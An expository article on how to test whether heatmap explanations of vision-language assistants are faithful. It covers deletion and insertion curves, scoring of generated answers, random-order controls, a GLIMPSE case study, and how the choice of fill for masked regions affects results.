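# Testing whether image-region explanations of vision-language assistants are faithful

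## What a region map claims and what would make it faithful

A vision-language assistant is a generative model that takes an image and text and writes a text answer. Much of the research on explaining these assistants uses LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, three model families with downloadable weights. When an assistant answers a question about a photograph or a chest X-ray, users often want to know which part of the image the answer depends on. The usual explanation is a heatmap, or region map, which gives each patch or pixel of the image a score said to show how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers and later adapted them to assistants.

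A region map is meant to show which parts of an image a model used to produce its answer, and it is faithful if it shows this correctly. A map can be wrong even when it highlights exactly the object a person would point to, because the model may have reached its answer some other way. Nobody can read what the model used directly from a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to test maps indirectly.

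### From image to answer

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) uses the example question "Is there a tennis racket?" Suppose someone asks an assistant this about a photograph of a player on a court.

Most assistants process a photograph and a question in the way *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes for the first LLaVA. They cut the photograph into a grid of square patches. A vision encoder, which in LLaVA is the image half of a network called CLIP, turns the patches into vectors. A projector then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so that H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the result. The columns of H are visual tokens, which join the question's tokens in the input sequence. A language decoder uses this sequence to compute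 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

The grid of visual tokens is fairly coarse. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 × 336 pixels and produces 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, one for every 14 × 14 pixels. InternVL3.5 starts from 448 × 448 pixels and a 32 × 32 grid, then merges each block of four tokens into one, which leaves 256. A map drawn over tokens cannot show detail smaller than one token, and a distant racket may fill only two or three.

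A visual token can also carry information from outside its own patch of the image. The encoder is a transformer whose layers mix information between patches, so the vector at the racket's position may carry information about the court, and vice versa. Newer designs add other routes for image information. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the decoder. A method that follows only the tokens at the decoder's input misses part of what the image contributes to such a model.

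### The number a map explains

Every test of a map needs a target score, the number whose changes the map is supposed to explain. For a one-word answer, this can be the probability of "Yes", its logarithm, or the margin between "Yes" and "No". *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses the margin for medical assistants. The choice of score can determine whether a patch looks influential or irrelevant. If an assistant gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999 and "No" 0.001, and hiding a patch halves the odds of "Yes", the probability of "Yes" falls only to about 0.998, while the margin in log-probability falls by 0.69.

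The probability of a longer answer, such as "Yes, there is a tennis racket in the player's hand", is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Ky and colleagues add up the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the sum back into a probability.

When a tester hides part of the image, the assistant may write a different sentence, which leaves no common number for comparing the two answers. Teacher forcing solves this by keeping the original answer fixed. The tester feeds that answer to the model along with the altered image and reads off the probability the model gives to each token. The term comes from training, where the model predicts each token from the given text rather than from its own earlier output (*Soft Teacher Forcing*, 2026). One pass through the model scores the whole answer. *Focus Matters* (2026) used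 this method to rescore a fixed set of captions after altering some of the model's internal vectors. In one version of the experiment, the log-probability of objects the model had invented fell by 0.156 on average, while that of objects really in the picture fell by only 0.020.

Teacher forcing has a drawback, because the fixed words make later words easier to predict without the image. After "Yes, there is a tennis", the token "racket" is likely whatever the image contains. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, found this in an answer by LLaVA-1.5 that named Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture. When they blurred the picture completely, words such as "was" and "by" and the later pieces of the name kept nearly the same probability. They therefore keep only the tokens whose log-probability is higher with the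 real image than with the blurred one by more than a threshold, and sum the log-probabilities of those tokens to get the target score. They always leave out the first token, since it largely settles the structure of the sentence. This rule is sensible for descriptions, but in a yes-or-no answer it would usually discard the decision itself.

### Families of map

The maps that take the least computation use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token in a transformer layer draws on the others. Raw attention takes the weights from the position where the answer begins to the visual tokens and averages them, often over a range of layers. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers to include indirect routes. Neither method uses the target score, so at a given position the maps for "Yes" and "No" are identical. Some tokens, known as attention sinks,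 receive a lot of attention even though the answer hardly depends on them.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target score, which is how fast the score would change if the weight changed slightly. Grad-CAM does something similar with a layer's features. It weights each feature channel by the score's gradient for that channel and adds the weighted channels into one map.

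Relevance propagation starts from the answer token's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability, and distributes it backwards layer by layer. The contributions in each layer sum to that logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. AttnLRP is a version for transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that runs a single backward pass with altered gradient rules at the attention and normalization layers, then multiplies the result by the input.

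Two methods are designed for generated text. LLaVA-CAM applies a smoothed version of Grad-CAM to the probabilities of single tokens. TAM, from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), draws one activation map per generated token and reduces redundant activation. In one of that paper's examples, an ordinary activation map gave the word "with" and the full stop higher values than the objects in the picture.

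Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the target score as the input changes step by step from a blank image to the real one.

The remaining families of methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion hides each region in turn and records the change in an occlusion effect map. RISE covers the image with many random masks and gives each region the average score of the masks that left it visible. *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) estimates Shapley values, which measure a region's average effect across many combinations of other visible regions. To save computation, it scores 1,000 masked versions of the image and trains a small network to imitate the assistant on that one image. Other methods search for the best mask. iGOS++, which Xing and colleagues adapted to assistants, optimizes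 a mask for deletion and insertion together, so it directly optimizes quantities that one of the standard tests measures. EAGLE, introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), ranks regions by adding them one at a time. Such searches can be slow. EAGLE took 258 seconds to explain a caption by LLaVA-1.5, while LLaVA-CAM took 15.

### Faithful and plausible

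A map is plausible if it agrees with what a person would expect the model to use. Zhu and colleagues measured this by asking 60 people questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" and having them mark the three patches in a 12 × 12 grid that mattered most to their answer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top patch of the Shapley map was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest human choice, compared with 3.6 for the top patch of an attention-based tool. These distances measure agreement with people, which would be evidence about the model only if the model answered the way people do.

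A model's answer about whether an object is present often depends on the background as well as the object itself. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2 recognized a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of unusual settings such as a warehouse. When shown a street without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as it did for a random image without one. The pattern holds across objects and models. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, Qwen3.5 recognized objects in 96.9% of images that contained the most influential background cue and in 86.4% of those that lacked it. Images with and without a cue may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the object, and choosing the most influential cue for each object favours large gaps. The study also removed the object's own patches before they reached the encoder. Qwen2-VL still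 answered that the object was there in 35.3% of COCO images with a strong cue, compared with 15.1% of those without and 5.5% of entirely black images. Images with holes are unusual inputs, which may inflate the first two rates but does not readily explain why the rate is more than twice as high when the cue is present.

Suppose the assistant correctly answers "Yes" to the racket question, but mainly because of the court and the player's white clothes. A map that highlights the racket would look plausible but be unfaithful, while a faithful map would highlight the court and look like a mistake. Mixed cases are probably more common. Llama-3.2 found most of the hydrants outside streets, so it must have used the hydrant as well as the street.

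Whether an answer is correct also doesn't show whether its region map is faithful. Xing and colleagues show counting questions where LLaVA-1.5 found the right region but still miscounted, and others that it answered correctly from irrelevant regions, though the second finding assumes that their own map is faithful. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) found that a medical assistant's raw attention maps were closely similar for paired scans where it answered correctly from one and wrongly from the other.

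### Necessary and sufficient regions

"What the model used" can mean two things. A region is necessary if the model stops giving the answer when the region is removed, and sufficient if the model gives the answer from that region alone. Chen and colleagues score both, holding the earlier words of the answer fixed. The sufficiency score is the sum of the probabilities of the chosen answer tokens when only region S is visible. The necessity score is the sum of one minus each token's probability when only S is hidden. Their method, EAGLE, looks for regions that make the total of the two scores large.

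A region can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, and the reverse is also possible. If two rackets lie on the court, either may be sufficient for "Yes", but neither is necessary because the other remains if one is removed. For "Is the racket in the player's left hand?", the racket may be necessary but not sufficient, since the answer also depends on the hand. A single colour scale cannot show this distinction. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ without either being wrong, if one ranks regions by how much removing them damages the answer and the other by how well they support it alone. Testing sufficiency also requires a baseline, because if the assistant would say "Yes" to a blank picture, every patch looks sufficient.

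### How much the image mattered

A region map shows where in the image the support for an answer lies, but usually not how much support the image gave compared with the text. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that this makes separate maps for image and text misleading. In his hypothetical example, a diagnostic model receives a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. One heatmap marks the lungs and another marks words in the notes, so a clinician infers that the model checked the X-ray. But the conclusion came from the phrase "common cold" in the notes and would have been the same without the image. Heatmap software commonly makes this worse by stretching each map to the full colour scale, so that a map of negligible effects looks as vivid as any other.

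Agarwal's remedy is to measure each input's influence by replacing it with something neutral, such as a blank image or empty text. The replacement changes the model's output by Δf and the explanation by ΔE, and he requires that ΔE ≥ α·Δf − β for constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. The explanation must then change at least in proportion to the model's dependence on the input. He also wants the explanation to stay the same when the image doesn't affect the output, but the inequality doesn't ensure this. When Δf = 0, it requires only that ΔE ≥ −β, which every explanation satisfies. He would need to add an upper limit on ΔE. The demand is still sound, and for region maps it means reporting the image's total effect next to the map.

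Agarwal also calls for artificial tasks in which the true contribution of each input is known, which is one of four kinds of test now in use:

- Deletion and insertion curves track the target score as regions disappear or return in the map's order. They measure whether the highest-ranked regions move the score most. For the racket question, Ky and colleagues got an almost flat deletion curve even from a box drawn around the correct object.
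- Randomization tests replace the model's learned weights with random ones, or change the image or question, and check whether the map changes too. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned.
- Known-evidence images are built or filtered so that the region the answer depends on is known. They show whether the map finds it.
- Comparison with an occlusion effect map checks the scores region by region, to see whether they rise and fall with the measured effect of hiding each one.

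## Deletion and insertion curves for a generated answer

If a region map ranks the parts of an image correctly, hiding its top regions should quickly lower the target score, and showing only those regions should quickly restore it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned these expectations into two measures for image classifiers, called deletion and insertion. They wanted a test that needs no human annotation and that gives a high score to a map that highlights the background when the classifier depends on it.

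The deletion procedure sets pixels to zero from most to least important on the map, a fixed number at a time, and records the probability of the original class after each step. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each curve is summarized by the area under it. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 classifier, maps from the RISE masking method had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Low deletion areas are easy to reach on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes, and the probability of any one of them can fall close to zero once the picture is gone. An assistant answering a yes-or-no question may still give "Yes" a probability of one half for an empty picture, so its deletion area can't fall nearly as far.

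### The procedure step by step

For an assistant, the test runs as follows:

1. Fix the answer. The assistant answers from the intact image, and the tester keeps the tokens of that answer for the whole test. Ky and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so a second run gives the same answer.
2. Rank the patches by their scores in the map, highest first.
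3. Hide the first group of patches by putting the fill in their place. For insertion, start from an image that consists entirely of fill and restore the first group.
4. Encode the altered image again. The encoder mixes information between patches, so removing visual tokens after encoding would leave traces of the hidden region in the tokens that remain.
5. Rescore the fixed answer by teacher forcing.
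6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next group until no patches are left, then compute the area under the scores.

Hiding patches one at a time would take 576 passes through LLaVA-1.5 for every curve, so testers work with groups of patches. Ky and colleagues measure each curve at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the patches in steps of 10%, so each group holds about 58 patches. The order within a group therefore doesn't affect the curve. If the racket covers three patches, a map can rank them anywhere in its first 57 places and get the same result.

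Ky and colleagues write the areas as integrals. Let f be the target score, I the image, T the question and I_k the highest-ranked fraction k of the patches. I ∖ I_k is the image with those patches hidden, and I_∅ ∪ I_k is the emptied image with only those patches restored:

Deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(I ∖ I_k, T) dk

Insertion area = ∫₀¹ f(I_∅ ∪ I_k, T) dk

SRG = insertion area − deletion area

A good map has a low deletion area, a high insertion area and therefore a high SRG. The tester has only the scores f₀, f₁, …, f_K, taken at the start and after each of K equal groups is deleted or inserted. The trapezoid rule gives the area under each curve as (f₀/2 + f₁ + … + f_{K−1} + f_K/2) / K.

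### An example with four regions

This example reuses the racket question with a photograph of two rackets lying on a court. Regions A and B each contain one racket, while C and D contain only court. The target score is the probability of "Yes", and the numbers are invented.

The assistant gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for the full image and 0.10 when everything is hidden. With no rackets visible, the probability is 0.15 with one court region and 0.20 with both. With one racket visible, it is 0.84 without any court region, so either A or B is nearly enough on its own. It rises to 0.86 with one court region and 0.88 with both. With both rackets visible, it is 0.86 without any court region and 0.89 with one.

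A map that ranks the regions in the order A, B, C, D produces deletion scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Its deletion area is (0.45 + 0.88 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.4325, the lowest of any order in this example. The table compares this area with the areas for two other orders and with the average over all 24 orders.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area | SRG |
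|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.88, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.4325 | 0.10, 0.84, 0.86, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.7725 | 0.34 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.5975 | 0.10, 0.84, 0.86, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.7725 | 0.175 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.90, 0.89, 0.86, 0.84, 0.10 | 0.7725 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.4325 | −0.34 |
| Average of all orders | 0.90, 0.885, 0.75, 0.495, 0.10 | 0.6575 | 0.10, 0.495, 0.75, 0.885, 0.90 | 0.6575 | 0 |

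Even for the best order, the first deletion barely lowers the score, because the racket in B still supports the answer. The score drops sharply only when both rackets are gone. The order A, C, B, D puts one racket first and the other third. Its insertion area equals the best order's, but its deletion area is closer to the random average than to the best order's. A map can score well on insertion by ranking one sufficient region first, but to score well on deletion it must also rank the duplicate near the top.

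The same areas appear in both columns because insertion is deletion in the reverse order, as long as both use the same fill. An image with A and B hidden is identical to an emptied image with C and D restored. Deleting A, B, C, D therefore produces the same five images as inserting D, C, B, A, but in reverse, and the two areas are equal. (Swapping C with D, or A with B, makes no difference in this example.) So SRG compares the damage from removing the top-ranked regions first with the damage from removing the bottom-ranked ones first. The equality doesn't hold for the original protocol of Petsiuk and colleagues, which fills with a constant value for deletion and with blur for insertion. The next section covers the effects of that choice.

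*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts at the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far away from it, in that paper a black one. The paper also observes that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out a few regions sharply, and insertion to maps that spread their scores more widely. It uses this to explain why its own method led on deletion while RISE did well on insertion. However, a complete deletion curve ends at the same black picture, so the argument about starting points works best for good maps. Their deletion scores drop sharply early on, so the later, stranger images add little to the area under the curve.

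### Scoring many words at once

A single word is easy to score by its probability given the image and the words before it. Petsiuk and colleagues used this probability to explain words in captions, such as "horse" in "A horse and carriage on a city street". *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise scores a word in an assistant's answer by its log-probability with all earlier words fixed.

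A whole answer needs a rule for combining its tokens. Ky and colleagues multiply the probabilities, which suits their short target answers, such as "Yes" or the letter of an option. In a long answer the product shrinks with every token. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005, which leaves the whole curve squeezed against zero. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, explain responses that include the model's written reasoning, and they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

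f = exp( (1/n) · Σ log p(y_t | altered input, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

Here n is the number of generated tokens and y_t is the token at position t. For the fifty tokens above, this gives 0.9.

*DEX-AR* (2026) uses perplexity, which is one divided by this geometric mean. Perplexity rises as the answer becomes less likely, so a high area is good for deletion and a low area is good for insertion, instead of the reverse. The steps at which the answer is least likely also dominate the area, because geometric means of 0.5 and 0.01 become perplexities of 2 and 100. Readers comparing two papers have to check which score each one used, even if they only want to compare how the papers rank the methods.

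Averaging over all tokens can also hide a large change in the few that depend on the image. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and only "racket" depends on the image. If hiding the racket cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by only 11%. In a 200-token answer, it falls by about 1%. Function words such as "is" and "of" make up much of any sentence, and many of them can be predicted from the grammar alone.

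Researchers disagree about what to do with these words. Xing and colleagues drop tokens that the image hardly affects, using the rule described in the previous section. On maps for LLaVA-1.5, they compared this with using the joint probability of the complete answer. On MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP fails to tell apart, their selection lowered the deletion area from 0.403 to 0.366 and raised the insertion area from 0.784 to 0.811. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions meant to require the image, insertion improved from 0.906 to 0.953, but deletion got slightly worse, from 0.286 to 0.292. On CV-Bench, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The selection seems to help a little, but not on every benchmark.

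In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) keeps function words when combining the maps of single tokens into one, arguing that they matter a great deal to how a model generates text and often have clean maps. This argument has some merit, since whether an assistant writes "is" or "are" can depend on how many rackets it detected.

### Normalization and small budgets

Xing and colleagues and Shen both rescale the scores so that answers with different starting points become comparable. If L(k) is the score after step k, L_full the score for the intact image and L_blur the score for a completely blurred one, the normalized score is

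N(k) = (L(k) − L_blur) / (L_full − L_blur)

N is 1 for the intact image and 0 for the blurred one. It falls below 0 when a partly restored image makes the answer less likely than the blurred image does.

Normalization removes part of the dilution problem. When L is a mean log-probability, any token whose probability never changes cancels out of the formula. Tokens whose probabilities drift slightly for reasons unrelated to the question don't cancel, and they add noise to every step. This noise becomes serious when the image contributes little to the answer. If L_full is −0.20 and L_blur is −0.25, a random change of 0.05 in L moves N by 1. Xing and colleagues leave such answers out before they compare maps. Normalization also hides how much the image mattered, because it rescales a gap of 0.05 and a gap of 5 to the same 0-to-1 range. Reporting L_full − L_blur beside the area would restore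 that information.

Shen also stops the curves early, after 5%, 15% or 30% of the patches, and divides the area by the share of patches used, b, so the deletion area becomes (1/b) · ∫₀ᵇ N(k) dk. Shen does this because the early steps isolate the most highly ranked regions, where methods differ most. In deletion, stopping early also avoids images with almost everything missing. It also fits how people read a heatmap, since they look at the brightest spots and ignore the order of the rest.

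Deletion is a weaker test at small budgets when evidence is duplicated. In the four-region example with a budget of one region, the deletion area is 0.89 for the best order and 0.895 for the order C, D, A, B (without normalization), so deletion hardly separates a map of the rackets from a map of the court. Insertion with the same budget separates them easily, at 0.47 against 0.125. The two curves also no longer mirror each other, because the first 30% of a deletion curve corresponds to the last 30% of an insertion curve that adds patches in reverse order. Both measures therefore have to be reported at small budgets, since deletion tests the top patches while everything else is still visible, and insertion tests what they contribute without the rest.

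### GLIMPSE as a case study

GLIMPSE, Shen's method, draws one map for an entire answer. It first computes a gradient-weighted attention map for each generated token, keeping only positive gradients and giving more weight to later layers and to attention heads and layers with a strong gradient signal. It then averages the token maps, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicted with high confidence and to tokens that relate closely to the question.

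Shen tested it on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Deletion removed patches in the map's order, and insertion restored them to a blurred image. The target score was the mean log-probability of the model's own answer, normalized as above. The baselines were raw attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM and an older form of gradient-weighted attention, which Shen ran once over all layers and once over the last 12. Shen averaged each baseline's token maps over the answer. Shen also ran the same test on maps of human attention.

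| Map | Deletion at 5% | Insertion at 5% | Deletion at 15% | Insertion at 15% | Deletion at 30% | Insertion at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.149 | 0.707 | 0.344 | 0.589 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.276 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.937 | −0.005 | 0.802 | 0.170 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.979 | 0.078 | 0.943 | 0.120 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
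| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.027 | 0.872 | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | −0.089 | 0.945 | 0.032 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.081 | 0.813 | 0.115 | 0.723 | 0.249 |

GLIMPSE beats every baseline at every budget, and by a fair margin at 30%. The baselines' ranking is much less stable. Gradient-weighted attention over the last 12 layers ranks fourth of the five baselines on insertion at 5%, but first at 15% and 30%. Reporting only one budget could make it look like one of the weakest baselines or the strongest.

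The human maps did better than GLIMPSE in all six columns, although the people who produced them knew nothing about the model. Shen treats them as an approximation of an ideal explanation. They are a useful reference but not an upper limit, because another order of patches could score better. The result suggests that on these questions the model mostly depends on the regions people look at. It also means that a map can do well on the curves without any access to the model, by marking what a person would mark.

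In a separate experiment, Shen measured how closely each map agreed with human attention, using VQA-HAT, a collection of questions about images with heatmaps of where people looked for the answer. Shen kept open-ended questions with heatmaps from at least three people and averaged the heatmaps for each question. GLIMPSE had a rank correlation of 0.250 with the human maps, compared with 0.171 for gradient-weighted attention over the last 12 layers and 0.015 for raw attention. Shen also standardized each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averaged it over the 5% of locations with the most human attention. GLIMPSE scored 1.014, and the next best map scored 0.591.

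The correlation of 0.250 between the GLIMPSE and human maps is low, given that their deletion areas at 5% differ by only 0.003. The maps may agree on the brightest spots and differ elsewhere, or deleting different patches may do equal damage. In either case, maps can differ even when their curves are similar. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked what type of tennis court a picture showed and correctly answered that it was a clay court. People looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines.

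Shen also compares the correlation of 0.25 with one of −0.20 from earlier work that used an iGOS++ explainer on VQA-HAT, and concludes that the choice of explanation method made assistants look less human than they are. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the earlier work used a different model and perhaps different questions, and the deletion and insertion comparison includes no iGOS++ map. Shen reports results for GLIMPSE's best-scoring settings, which gives it some advantage over baselines that were not tuned in the same way.

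### Why every curve needs a random order

Shen's table has no row for a random order of patches, so it doesn't show which baselines beat chance. As a rough estimate, if every patch contributed equally and independently, a random order would produce a straight line, with deletion areas of 0.975, 0.925 and 0.85 at the three budgets. Attention rollout, at 0.975, 0.945 and 0.901, does no better than that line. But real curves bend. In the four-region example, the random order has a normalized deletion area of about 0.70 over the full curve, compared with 0.50 for a straight line, because one racket usually survives the first removals. Rollout may therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than chance, and finding out which would require measuring a random curve.

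A random order has an expected SRG of zero when both curves use the same fill. The reverse of a random order is also a random order, so the average deletion and insertion areas are equal. Ky and colleagues use blur for both curves and include a random ranking. As expected, the random ranking's mean SRG for images is between −0.005 and 0.005 in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

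Their results show how much the control matters for interpreting the scores. For LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, attention rollout had an SRG of 0.141, while TAM scored −0.076, Grad-CAM −0.108 and LLaVA-CAM −0.133. A clearly negative value means that removing the patches a map ranked lowest hurt the answer more than removing the ones it ranked highest. Such a map's ranking differs from random, but in the wrong direction for this score. For Qwen2.5-VL, all eight methods scored between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, about the same as the random ranking, so ranking the methods for that model would reflect only noise. The maps may all be uninformative, or the curves may be too flat to separate good maps from bad ones, for example because the text alone determines the answer.

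The same check helps with tables that lack a random row. In Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, with only image patches removed, HETA has an insertion area of 0.497 and a deletion area of 0.463, while their own method, VTRACE, has 0.600 and 0.352. If both curves use the same fill, chance corresponds to a difference of zero, so HETA's difference of 0.034 is barely above chance and VTRACE's 0.248 is well above it. By insertion area alone, HETA would look about 80% as good as VTRACE.

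Random orders are a lenient control in that they scatter small holes over the whole image, while most maps remove connected patches, and a model may react differently to the two. A stricter control would keep the map's shape but move it to another part of the image. If the moved map affects the answer as much as the original does, the location of the highlighted region contributed nothing to the result.

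### What a good curve supports

When a map clearly beats such controls, its ranking of regions carries information about this target score under this fill. This helps a developer who wants to know which patches an assistant can do without. It doesn't show that any single region's score is right, because the curve uses only the ranking. Scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 produce the same curve as 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 if ties are broken in the same order, even though the first map highlights one region and the second is nearly uniform.

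A good curve also doesn't establish that a map is correct, because different maps can have equally good curves. In the racket example, the order B, A, D, C has exactly the same areas as A, B, C, D, so the curves can't show which racket the assistant relied on when both were visible. Every point after the first describes the model's behaviour on an altered picture, and with A hidden the assistant may rely on a racket it had ignored before. Methods that search for the mask with the best curve can exploit such reactions, so their areas need more cautious interpretation than those of methods that don't use the curves to choose a mask.

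## What replaces the removed part of the image

Every pixel in an image must have some value, so every deletion test has to fill the region it removes, and the fill itself can change the target score. If a tester paints the racket black and the probability of "Yes" falls, the assistant may have lost its evidence, or the black patch may have made the picture so unlike the assistant's training images that its output became unreliable, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

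The second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on intact photographs was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs but 0.5% accurate on masked ones. When they trained new networks on masked photographs, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from the masked photographs looking unlike those it was trained on.

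### Strange images and revealing outlines

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this problem missingness bias. As they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that resemble a picture with black squares in it. With a quarter of the image masked, most predictions were no longer closely related to the prediction for the unmasked image.

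A test with this fill may not distinguish good maps from bad ones. Jain and colleagues hid the top regions of four explanations of the same ResNet-50 predictions. One explanation came from that network, two came from other networks and one was random. Hiding the regions changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four.

The opposite error occurs when the outline of a mask reveals what it hides. If a map marks the racket pixel by pixel, deleting those pixels leaves a racket-shaped hole, and the model may still be likely to answer "Yes". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on only the masks from several explanation methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

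They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side of the equation is what the test measures. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's outline. The third term offsets the second if the fill makes the outline hard to recover. A uniform fill shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and the outline's information counts in full.

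Rong and colleagues trained their classifier on masks, so the 80% shows how much information the outlines contain, but not how much an assistant would use. Coarse patches also remove detail from the outline. A racket that covers three tokens leaves a hole with no recognizable shape, though a large object can still leave a clear silhouette.

### Black, grey, mean, blur and generated content

Black is the most common fill, but it has few advantages beyond simplicity. It creates hard edges and can be mistaken for image content. On a chest X-ray, for example, air is dark, so a black square may look like a finding. Papers that report "zero" masking may not have used black, because image encoders usually subtract a mean colour from the pixels first, and a zero inserted after that step represents the mean colour, which is greyish.

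Filling the removed region with grey or the dataset's mean colour produces less contrast but still leaves a uniform patch. Filling each region with its own average colour hides much less. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this fill with six fixed colours and with random colours, and found that it was the least effective at hiding information and became less effective as the regions got smaller. In an assistant with 576 patches, filling every patch this way would turn the photograph into a 24 × 24 thumbnail, in which a person might still recognize a tennis court.

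Blur avoids hard edges but keeps colours and rough shapes, and the tester must also choose its strength. Weak blur may leave a large racket recognizable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes blur and inpainting as good candidates but notes that the field has no agreed best way to erase information.

Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, either by continuing the surrounding colours or with a generative model. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to do this for microscope images of tissue, because ordinary masks there produce images unlike real samples. The result looks natural, but the generator may put the evidence back. If the racket disappears from the hand of a player in mid-swing, a good generator will probably draw another racket. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*,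 describe what an ideal version would compute. It would average the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the hole, given the visible part S:

f(x_S) = Σ f(x_S, filled part) · p(filled part | x_S)

The test then measures what the region adds beyond what the rest of the picture already implies. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the effect of having no racket in the picture. A single generated fill can also introduce evidence for some other answer, and averaging over many fills multiplies the compute required.

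Blücher and colleagues also propose a way to compare fills without a map. They hide a growing number of random regions and measure the area under the curve of the original class's probability. A high area means the classifier still recognizes the original content. The choice of fill affected this area more than any other design choice. The area's typical spread was 0.188 across fills, compared with 0.074 across the number of regions, 0.055 across models and 0.037 across region shapes.

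However, people can't judge a fill by eye. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. With the mean fill, the standard network soon lost the correct class, while the other predicted it confidently even for heavily masked images, apparently because it had learned to ignore uniform patches during training. A high area can also mean either that the fill is harmless or that it fails to hide anything, as with a weak blur.

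### Altering pixels or dropping tokens

With an assistant, the tester can also remove tokens instead of changing pixels. Jain and colleagues did this at the input of a vision transformer, before its layers had mixed information between patches. The network never received the hidden patches, so no fill was needed, and it kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image removed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the same approach. It is harder to apply to an assistant because the decoder then receives fewer visual tokens than usual. A model that merges blocks of four tokens, such as InternVL3.5, also needs a rule for blocks that have lost only some of their tokens.

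It is cheaper to drop visual tokens after the encoder, because the encoder then has to run only once per image. By that point, though, the content of each patch has spread. In simplified form, an attention layer updates the vector of patch i by adding

Σ_j a_ij · v_j

where v_j is the content taken from patch j and a_ij is the attention weight. If patch r shows the racket, every other patch i receives a_ir · v_r. Dropping token r doesn't remove these contributions, and later layers spread them further.

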